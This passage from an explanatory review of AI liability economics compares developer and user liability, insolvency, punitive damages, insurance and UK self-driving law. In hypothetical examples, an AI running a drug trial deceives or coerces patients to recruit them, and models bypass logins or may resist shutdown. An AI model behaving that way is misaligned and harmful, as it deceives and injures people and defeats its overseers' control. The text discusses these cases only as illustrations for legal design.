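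If the developer is liable, each percentage point of accuracy saves it 0.03 in expected damages, so it invests. But the user stops paying to check whether the AI is wrong, because even when someone gets hurt, the 4 the user gained from the risk offsets the 4 it lost in reputation. The developer also still invests too little, because another percentage point of accuracy would be worth 0.044 to everyone together, and the developer ignores the part that benefits the user.

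### Why the better rule changes as AI improves

The table applies the formulas of De Chiara and colleagues to three levels of baseline accuracy. The last column is the average gain to society after subtracting harm, checking and investment.

| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the user check? | Chance of harm | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | User | 40% | Yes | 1.8% | 0.81 |
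| 40% | Developer | 55% | No | 6.7% | 0.60 |
| 80% | User | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | User | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

When the AI is inaccurate, the user's checking prevents more harm than the developer's investment does, so making the user liable is better. Once baseline accuracy passes about 65%, developer liability gives the larger gain. At 90%, the user wouldn't check under either rule, so user liability no longer has an advantage.

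More investment does not always mean less harm. At a baseline accuracy of 80%, developer liability produces a more accurate AI and a larger gain than user liability, but harm is almost three times as likely because nobody checks the AI's recommendations. The gain is still larger because checking costs money and leads users to discard some recommendations that were right by luck. A legislature that cared only about preventing harm would keep the user liable until accuracy approached 89%, where users stop checking.

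Better tools for checking an AI's output can lead its developer to invest less than it should in accuracy. If the developer expects users to catch 80% of hallucinations, each point of accuracy saves it only 0.006 in damages, instead of 0.03. A better baseline can also lower the combined profit of the developer and user if it makes the AI just accurate enough for users to stop checking, because the developer must then spend heavily to replace those checks.

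Some users risk a larger reputational loss. If that loss were above 13.3 instead of 4, the professional in the illustration would follow a recommendation to take the risk only if the AI were accurate enough, even if the developer paid the damages. Developer liability can then have the opposite of the expected effect. A doctor who fears for their reputation and knows they will be tempted to skip the check may avoid an AI that they would have used and checked if they had been liable themselves.

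These results depend on the developer's investment being hidden. If users could see an AI's accuracy, they would pay for improvements, and user liability would produce the right investment and the right amount of checking, as it does in Hay and Spier's model when customers can pay. Trusted outside tests could therefore matter as much as who is liable. The results also depend on the activity being dangerous. If the chance of bad conditions were below about 17%, the professional would take the risk even without AI. Users would then make the same choices under both rules, and developer liability would always be better because it adds investment.

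### Sharing the loss or making it conditional

Splitting the damages between developer and user gives each part of the right incentive. When the user pays a larger share, the user checks better but the developer invests less, so the best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more. Abolishing liability combines the faults of both rules, since the user checks too little and the developer invests nothing.

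De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule under which the developer pays if the user checked the AI's output, and the user pays otherwise. Users then check too often, sometimes only to escape liability. When the AI is good enough that users don't check, the developer owes nothing and stops investing. For moderately accurate AI, though, the rule can lead users to check while the developer still invests, so plain user liability is best in fewer cases.

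The rule also requires proof that the user checked, and that proof may come from the AI system itself. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) points out that developers can design both the medical recommendations and the record that will later determine their own liability. For example, a medical AI could ask the doctor to click a box confirming every recommendation, which would create evidence of checking even if the doctor had read nothing.

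In another medical model, from *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) find that as AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability either falls steadily or first rises and then falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is. If a legislature named the liable party once and never revisited the choice, a rule that was right at first could therefore become wrong as AI improved.

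### Users who overestimate their own attention

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, users can't see the developer's investment, but they understand their own behavior. In Obidzinski and Oytana's *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), users can see how capable a system is, but some don't realize how inattentive they will be when they use it.

In one example, a company with no competitors makes a partly autonomous system, such as a car that sometimes needs its driver to take over. The effort of taking over counts as a loss of 40 for the driver. The more the car drives itself, the less attentive the driver becomes, so each takeover does more harm.

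| System | Chance that the driver must take over | Expected harm when they do | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The more autonomous system is the best for society. However, 25% of drivers ignore the harm their inattention can cause and value the system only for the effort it saves. These drivers will pay 16 for the less autonomous system (40% of 40) and 32 for the more autonomous one (80% of 40). If the company charges these prices and drivers pay for any harm, it earns 16 − 5 = 11 from the less autonomous system and 32 − 25 = 7 from the more autonomous one, so it builds the less autonomous system.

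Under strict liability for the maker, expected damages of 12 and 6 reduce these profits to −1 and 1, so the company now prefers the better system. But the other 75% of drivers know their limits and would pay 42 for it, since it would spare them most of the effort and all of the damages. If the company raises the price to 42, it earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2, even though the quarter of drivers who most underestimate their inattention go back to driving entirely by themselves.

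The example needs two corrections. First, when drivers are liable, those who foresee the harm would pay only 14 for the less autonomous system, so the company would earn 9 from selling it to everyone, not 11. It would still choose that system. Second, and more importantly, under strict liability the company could sell the less autonomous system to the 75% for 26 and earn 5.5, more than from any other option. Strict liability would then produce the worse system and fewer users, at a total cost to society of 44.5, compared with 41 when drivers are liable.

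That outcome agrees with the general result Obidzinski and Oytana prove. When the company sells to everyone, bearing a larger share of the damages leads it to invest more in autonomy. When it sells only to customers who foresee their inattention, its share doesn't affect its investment, because these customers will pay a dollar more for each dollar of damages the company takes over. A larger share also gives the company more reason to raise the price and exclude the other customers.

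These results assume a monopoly and drivers who misjudge themselves. Obidzinski and Oytana expect competing companies to sell the two groups different systems, and the system for drivers who ignore their inattention to have too little autonomy. In another version of the model, every driver foresees their inattention and can make an effort to stay alert. Under the best rule, the maker then pays nothing, because drivers have a reason to stay alert and the price already rewards the maker for reducing harm.

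Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study users who overestimate the AI advising them, rather than misjudging themselves. A developer can exploit this mistake by investing too little or too much in accuracy. Making the developer pay a larger share reduces its profit from doing so, and may also lead users to put more effort into their own judgment. By contrast, users in De Chiara and colleagues' model generally check less when the developer pays. The results differ partly because the developer's response can change the AI's accuracy, and therefore the value of the user's own effort.

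### Damages greater than the harm

A developer may also give an AI system too much autonomy. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider a system that can cause ordinary accidents and carries a small risk of harm too large for any firm to pay for in full. They find that making the firm pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it reduces research.

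For example, suppose a software firm would earn $12,000 by letting its purchasing agent make payments without asking for confirmation. Doing so would add $10,000 of expected ordinary harm and $6,000 of expected extreme harm, which the firm could never pay for. If damages equal the ordinary harm, the firm expects to owe $10,000 and makes the change, although society loses $4,000. If damages are 1.6 times the ordinary harm, the firm expects to owe $16,000 and keeps requiring confirmation. The additional $6,000 in expected damages stands in for the extreme harm that the court could not charge to the firm.

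This works because autonomy increases both risks together, and it also works for research that reduces them together. If an agent with the same risks were already in use, research that halved both would prevent $8,000 of expected harm and save the firm $8,000 in damages. But research that removed only the extreme risk would prevent $6,000 of harm and save the firm nothing, however high the damages for ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua find that no liability rule produces fully efficient results when research targets only the extreme risk. In a later version, they add that regulation limiting such risks can perform better than liability.

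Training a model not to bypass logins could prevent many ordinary losses, and courts can make the developer pay for those losses if they occur. Research on whether a much more capable model would resist shutdown might prevent only a disaster, so even large damages for everyday accidents would give a developer little reason to fund it.

Liability can fail to produce the right amount of research even without extreme risks. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a monopoly that does research to let a robot handle more situations alone, and then maintains the robot after the sale. Users choose how much care to take when they control the robot themselves. Strict liability and negligence both lead to efficient maintenance and care. But under either rule, the monopoly may spend too much or too little on research, because its pricing affects how many robots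 it sells, which determines how much the research is worth. No combination of rules is always best.

### One developer and many deployers

In the models so far, one company sells directly to the user. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a developer that supplies competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots use the same AI model. The developer first chooses how much safety data to collect and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Deployers can add their own safety data before competing for customers.

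A deployer's cost for each sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's safety data and k is the deployer's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data carries over to the deployer's task, and β measures how quickly data reduces accidents. The constant a represents costs that safety data can't reduce, and b represents those it can. Each additional piece of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

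Every deployer has a target level of safety and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If the developer supplies more, deployers add less, but total safety never falls. Deployers generally aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a deployer such as a travel agency has lower costs if it has fewer accidents and also takes customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the agency but not the industry. The extra safety is excessive only in terms of industry profit, which leaves out harm to outsiders.

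The developer, by contrast, may invest too little. Its safety data helps every deployer, but it has to bargain with each one for a share of the benefit. In an invented example, safety training would cost a lab $400,000 and save each of ten deployers $60,000, or $600,000 in total. If the lab can collect only half of each deployer's saving through higher fees, it receives $300,000 and skips the training. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the lab more, but each negotiates separately. With 20 deployers, the lab would receive $600,000 and do the training.

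The developer also invests more in safety when deployers pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each use. A charge for each use raises deployers' costs on every sale, which limits how much the developer can collect.

### When liability only raises the price

In Tsoy's main model, only deployers bear the cost of accidents. Making the developer pay part of that cost changes only the fee that deployers pay the developer. For example, a deployer might pay a fee of $100 and expect $10 in accident costs. If the law moves $4 of those costs to the developer, the fee rises to $104. The deployer still spends $110 in total, the developer still makes the same profit, and both invest as much in safety as before.

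This is Coase's argument applied to an AI supply chain, and it needs similar conditions. When the developer is liable in Tsoy's model, it bargains with the deployer over the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee, so it can insist on precautions that reduce its own liability. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, no contract fixes how carefully the user checks, so shifting liability changes what both parties do.

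Creating new liability affects investment differently from moving existing liability. If the developer and deployer must pay for harm that previously cost them nothing, each accident becomes more expensive for them, which encourages investment, but their business also becomes less profitable, which discourages it. Tsoy finds that investment rises if safety data can prevent most of the new cost, and falls if it can't. The wholesaler in the earlier example may currently have to bear its own loss. If so, making either firm pay would create new liability, and the finding that only the fee changes would not apply.

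Liability still gives developers an incentive to invest in safety if they pass its cost on to customers, as they probably will. Suppose a lab adds $10 to its price to cover expected damages of $10 per customer. If it then spends $3 per customer on testing that cuts expected damages to $2, it is $5 better off per customer until competition or bargaining lowers the price. The incentive disappears only if the lab's costs stay the same whatever it does, as with the flat tax that pays for vaccine injuries.

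Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright suits over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to investing more, because it will have to pay if it invests too little, even though its investment is hidden. This applies to harms the contract covers, and a developer has less commercial reason to cover harm to strangers.

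### When weak regulation reduces safety

A legislature can also require a minimum level of safety before anyone gets hurt. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a developer who builds a general-purpose model and a specialist (here called a deployer) who adapts it to a particular use. They agree beforehand how to divide the revenue. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

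In one invented example of how this could happen, a lab supplies a model with a safety score of 70 because it knows that deployers would add nothing. A new law then requires deployers to bring the score to at least 60. The lab cuts its contribution to 40 because it knows that deployers must now add 20. The product meets the standard, but its score has fallen from 70 to 60.

Tsoy finds no such effect. In that model, a standard below the level deployers already choose changes nothing, and a higher one raises total safety, whether the law applies it to the deployers or to the developer. A standard that is too strict can still make AI unprofitable and drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Which result applies in practice depends on whether deployers would make up for a lab's cuts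 to safety without being told to. Travel agencies that lose customers after every mistake might, but deployers whose mistakes hurt only strangers probably would not.

Laufer and colleagues also find that stronger standards for both parties can leave both better off than no regulation. Each party may hesitate to invest if the other might not do its part, and the standards commit both. Such standards differ from assigning the whole loss to one party because each has a legal duty.

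### Whether a developer looks for harm at all

Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) find the same problem with fines. In their model, a firm can spend resources developing a product or investigating its potential harm. A regulator acts only after the product reaches the market and needs proof of harm to impose a fine.

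Suppose a product would earn 100 and proof of its harm would bring a fine of 40. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the firm earns 100 without investigating and 60 if it finds the harm, so it doesn't investigate. If the regulator bans the product unless someone has measured its harm, the firm earns nothing without evidence and 60 with it, so it has a reason to investigate. But if the fine were 100, the firm would earn nothing even with the evidence, so it would have no reason to investigate.

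Figueroa and colleagues prove that if fines, bans and budgets are set so that a regulator makes the right decisions after a product launches, the firm has no reason to investigate the product's safety before launch. To get the firm to investigate, a legislature has to accept some wrong decisions, such as bans on products that are probably safe. They assume that the firm's findings become public and that the firm can't easily change the product. An AI developer can often retrain its system or add a safeguard, so finding a danger early may be worth more to the developer than to the firm in their model.

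Competition makes each firm investigate less, because investigating takes resources away from the race to launch. Total investigation can still rise, since several firms are doing it. This is more likely when luck largely decides who wins the market, because a firm then loses less by diverting resources. Figueroa and colleagues motivate their model with the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team. The episode fits the model, but it can't show whether a different liability rule would have changed OpenAI's decision.

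Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough by itself. But if tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with developer liability comes close to the best possible result, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. The law would then decide in advance both who must test and who must pay. Tests may not be cheap, however, for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

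### What people did in a laboratory

Experiments can test whether people respond to liability as the models assume. In *AI devices and liability*, Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024) developed a three-party model and tested it in a laboratory. Participants played a scientist who provides the AI, a producer who sells a device that uses it, or a consumer who decides whether to buy the device.

Making the scientist and the producer liable reduced their misbehavior. Making consumers liable led them to do more to control the risk when the device was only partly autonomous. With a fully autonomous device, consumers had no control over the risk, and liability made them less inclined to buy.

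These results support the basic assumption that people take more care when they have to pay for harm. They are also consistent with the view of De Chiara and colleagues that user liability is useful mainly when users can reduce the risk. But a participant playing a scientist has no investors, insurers or lawyers, and does not have to choose between safety research and a faster launch. The experiment therefore can't show how much a real developer would spend on safety. Earlier laboratory work on liability, such as *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2017), did not concern AI.

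Boun My and colleagues conclude that producer liability is important to consumers' confidence in the technology, especially when a device is fully autonomous. A company selling such a device might therefore gain customers by accepting liability, even if the law allowed it to make them pay.

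## What happens when the harm is greater than the responsible party can pay?

Most models of AI liability assume that whoever owes damages can pay them, but an AI disaster could easily cost more than the developer is worth. Economists call a party that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the party's incentive to take care.

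Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion. The developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.

In the notation of the basic model, a firm with assets y smaller than the harm h minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h. It stops adding care when −p′(x)y = 1. At that point, another dollar of care would still prevent h/y dollars of expected harm, which is $100 in this example.

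### Why neither method solves the problem

The developer can't pay the $1 trillion, whether a statute makes it liable in advance or a court finds it at fault afterward. The liability rule still makes some difference. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk to 0.5%, preventing $5 billion of expected harm.

| Cost of the safeguard | Worthwhile for society? | Adopted under strict liability? | Adopted under negligence? |
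|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $80 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | No | No |

Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer only $50 million, because the remaining risk could still bankrupt it. Under negligence, a developer that adopts the safeguard owes nothing, so it saves the whole $100 million. Shavell found that negligence generally does better for this reason. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002), MacMinn found that strict liability can do better if care costs money. One reason is that a firm can't lose in a lawsuit what it has already spent on safety, which makes care slightly cheaper. With a 1% risk, this saves the firm at most one cent per dollar spent on care.

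Limited assets also affect which precautions a firm takes. An emergency plan that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society $9 billion on average but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Weil makes this point in Noema. The developer may also release models it shouldn't. If it expects to earn $1 billion from the model, it will release it despite $10 billion of expected harm.

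Holding a richer party liable can help. Residual-manufacturer liability makes the manufacturer pay what a customer can't, but it doesn't help if the manufacturer can't pay either. Firms can also move risks to companies with fewer assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could likewise limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts were willing to hold the parent liable.

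### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a disaster before one happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover only their injuries. But a system that deceives people to complete its task might have done something much worse, and the developer could not have been sure that the harm would be small.

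The calculation appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. The E terms measure how much precautions against compensable injuries also reduce the risk of disaster. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's kind of injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average for all compensable injuries.

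Suppose the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $2 billion. It also had a 50% chance of injuring patients, with total harm of $100 million, so C_T is $50 million. A patient with $1 million of injuries would receive another $40 million in punitive damages, or $80 million if that kind of injury were twice as closely connected to the disaster as the average. Punitive damages for all the patients would total $4 billion. The developer had a 50% chance of paying this, so its expected payment was $2 billion, the same as the expected harm from the disaster.

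The proposal works less well when small accidents are rare. If the chance of injuring patients had been 5%, punitive damages would have to total $40 billion. A developer worth $10 billion couldn't pay that, so it would expect to lose at most $500 million, a quarter of the right amount. If a danger gives no warning at all, there is nobody to sue, and Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that the method would then fail.

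Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. In a reply on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and says the formula should weight the E terms heavily. That would attach the largest penalties to the most revealing accidents, but a developer that eliminated every small accident would still pay nothing.

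Courts would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause a disaster by each route and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the expected harm. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he argues that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as their errors average out. But hindsight bias could push most of their estimates too high.

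Current US law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer of a dangerous model may not have shown. A legislature could change that requirement, but the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that ratios of ten to one or more would rarely be acceptable, and the ratio in the example is 40 to one.

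### Compulsory insurance

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure itself fully. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys cover for $100,000 of harm spends seven tenths of the premium on losses they could never have paid. A law can require full insurance anyway, but then, as with workers' compensation, the firm has a reason to take care only if its premium reflects how careful it is. If the premium doesn't, a fully insured firm takes no care, which is worse than if it were uninsured and had only its own assets at risk.

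The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that this requirement, like compulsory liability insurance, can exclude firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might cause $100,000 of harm on average but $2 million in a bad accident. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily afford the average harm.

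In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers make their customers safer and applies the results to frontier AI (the most advanced models). Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the article describes many cases in which insurers failed.

| | Insurers are more likely to reduce harm | Insurers are less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders | Small, frequent accidents, or injuries that appear decades later |
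| Customers | A few large firms | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its customers own | A subsidiary of the firm it insures |
| Market | One or a few insurers | Many rivals that can benefit from one another's safety work |
| Law | Clear, strict liability | Negligence, if hiding evidence costs less than preventing harm |

An insurer can reduce its payments by preventing accidents or by helping its customers win in court. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. Assigning strict liability to a named party in advance makes hiding such findings less useful, because the verdict doesn't depend on how careful the party was.

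The best evidence comes from pollution. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the industry, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. Groundwater contamination fell, and other environmental outcomes improved. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after private insurers that charged according to risk replaced a state fund. Trout reports that for frequent, minor pollution, insurance had only a weak benefit or made things worse.

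These results support compulsory insurance for harms that insurers can price and pay for. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to have a record of losses. Insurers have no such record for AI disasters, though they have sometimes coped without one. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

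A more basic limit is the amount of insurance a company can buy, which Trout estimates is at most about $20 billion. If the developer in the example bought that much on top of its own $10 billion, and the premium followed the risk exactly, halving the risk would save it $150 million instead of $50 million, but would still save society $5 billion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that the insurer is also judgment-proof for harms beyond the coverage, so the premium won't reflect them.

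Weil nevertheless expects insurance to reduce some extreme risk, because precautions such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents prevent both small and large accidents. Chen and Hua rely on the same overlap, but it does not encourage research that prevents only extreme harm.

Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was probably not the main problem for the largest AI companies, and considers the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders more important. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not have bankrupted them, though it might have bankrupted several startups. Trout's conclusion about ability to pay depends on that $20 billion figure, because a $1 trillion judgment would have exceeded the net assets of any of the four.

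Trout therefore recommends requiring only the leading developers to carry insurance, only against specified catastrophes, and for at least about $2 billion each. They could not insure through their own subsidiaries. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large policies, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would make insurers share the risk. A broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would attract more insurers but do little about disasters.

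Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

### How insurers treated AI risks in 2026

In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, said that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it.

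Most insurers' policies did not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses from chatbot errors, but these policies mostly cover ordinary business losses. Trout found that existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

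An insurance exclusion can make a solvent firm more careful, because the firm must pay for any excluded harm itself. But the insurer also loses its financial reason to inspect the firm's work. If a harm would bankrupt the firm with or without coverage, the exclusion barely changes the firm's incentives.

### How nuclear law names one payer

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, which they could not get for a disaster of unknown size. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy the $60 million of private cover then available, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total.

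Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operator of every licensed reactor must contribute. As of 2024, each site needed $500 million of insurance, and the contributions brought the total to roughly $16 billion. Victims can still sue a reactor's designer or supplier, but any damages come from the same fund.

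The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear installation the only party victims can sue. The operator is strictly liable, must carry insurance or other financial security, and can usually limit its liability to a set amount. This is an unusually complete assignment of liability in advance, since the law fixes who pays, where the money comes from and often the maximum payment before any accident.

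The Act's effect on safety is uncertain. The cap weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents, and suppliers face little risk of having to pay victims. But American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the required liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. A federal regulator also licenses and inspects every reactor, and the Act has covered the industry almost from the start, so there is no good comparison to isolate the effect of the liability rules.

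Removing the cap would not give the operator enough money to pay. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant, and required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and Tepco needed government support to pay it.

Weil suggests a similar shared liability for AI developers, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version modeled on the associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. If ten developers were each worth $10 billion, victims of a disaster could collect up to $100 billion. The developer that caused it would still lose only its own $10 billion, so sharing liability would make that developer safer only if the other nine, now with a stake in its conduct, inspected or restrained it. Developers might be reluctant to let their competitors do that.

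*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure these risks and charge each developer a fee equal to the expected harm. In the example, the fee would be $10 billion. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $5 billion, so the developer would buy even the $1 billion safeguard. A developer that couldn't afford the fee couldn't release the model. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays before any harm occurs, but somebody has to estimate the 1% chance of harm. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. Developers would save so much from a low estimate that the rewards for honesty might have to be very large.

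### Liability or safety regulation?

If a firm can't pay for the harm it might do, the state can require precautions directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Regulation is better if firms can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit. Liability is better if firms know more than regulators about the risks and precautions. It also usually costs less to administer, because lawsuits arise only after accidents.

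For frontier AI, the answers depend on the size of the harm.

| Test | Harm the developer can pay for | Harm that would bankrupt the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Favors liability | Favors liability, but less clearly |
| Ability to pay | Favors liability | Strongly favors regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Mixed | Favors regulation |
| Administrative cost | Favors liability | Mixed, since few developers need supervision |

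The knowledge test is the hardest for regulation to meet. Weil argues in the AXRP interview that the government doesn't know which steps would make a model safe, while liability gives the companies with most of the expertise a reason to find out. But even those companies don't fully know, and regulators can require tests, secure storage of model weights or access for outside inspectors without designing the safeguards themselves. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let regulators make developers investigate their models would also reduce the gap in knowledge.

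A developer could avoid being sued for an ordinary harm if the victim can't trace the harm back to it or has lost only money. After a large enough disaster, the courts might not be functioning.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mainly fill gaps until lawmakers regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. This argument is strong for harms that developers can pay for, but for larger harms it depends on punitive damages or insurance working much better than anyone has yet shown. Weil does not oppose regulation, but wants any statute to state that complying with it does not prevent lawsuits.

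Using both regulation and liability can also correct the errors that courts make. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson modeled firms that don't know how much care a court will require. Where this uncertainty leads firms to take too little care, a regulatory minimum can make them take more. The minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits already gives firms some incentive to take care.

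That advice works better for losses like the wholesaler's than for a trillion-dollar disaster. Liability gave the developer in the example a reason to spend at most $100 million on a safeguard worth $5 billion, so a regulator who set a low minimum and relied on lawsuits for further precautions would get very little beyond that minimum. A safety standard also doesn't make the developer pay for the harm that remains after it complies, so a developer that met even a strict standard could release too many risky models unless it also had to pay a fee for the remaining risk or get permission for each release.

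## How do the two methods work for self-driving cars?

A car crash rarely costs more than an insurer or a large carmaker can pay, so researchers can use self-driving cars to compare the two methods without the problem of bankruptcy. Britain has passed statutes that assign much of the responsibility in advance. American courts mostly divide the blame after a crash, as a federal jury in Miami did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver.

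### Britain's insurers pay first

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires a self-driving car's insurer to pay if the car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. People inside the car can claim too. A victim who was partly to blame receives less, and the person in charge receives nothing if the accident was caused entirely by their negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time.

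As Goudkamp explains, the insurer can then make its own claim against anyone else responsible. Suppose a car driving itself injures a cyclist, causing £500,000 of harm. The insurer pays the cyclist and can sue the carmaker, but it has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove, such as a defect in the car. The statute therefore sets in advance who pays the victim, but a court may still decide afterward who bears the loss.

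The carmaker's incentive to invest in safety depends partly on insurers' later claims against it. If insurers could recover the money in only 40% of cases, the maker would expect to pay for only 40% of the harm. But an insurer that handles many crashes is better able to prove a defect than a single cyclist is. Premiums could add to the incentive, because an insurer that sees one model crash more often can charge more to cover it, which makes the model harder to sell.

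The 2018 Act also gives owners a reason to be careful. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if these resulted from prohibited software changes or from failing to install an update that the person should have known was safety-critical. The insurer must still compensate other victims, but it can reclaim the money from the person at fault.

### Britain's named companies and protected users

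The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a system of safety regulation. The government may authorize a car only if it can drive safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, with nobody watching the road. Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances.

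This company does not automatically pay for crashes. Its main risk is that the government can suspend or withdraw the authorization if a car breaks a traffic rule, even if nobody gets hurt. One authorization can cover every car of a type, so losing it could cost far more than the damages for a single crash.

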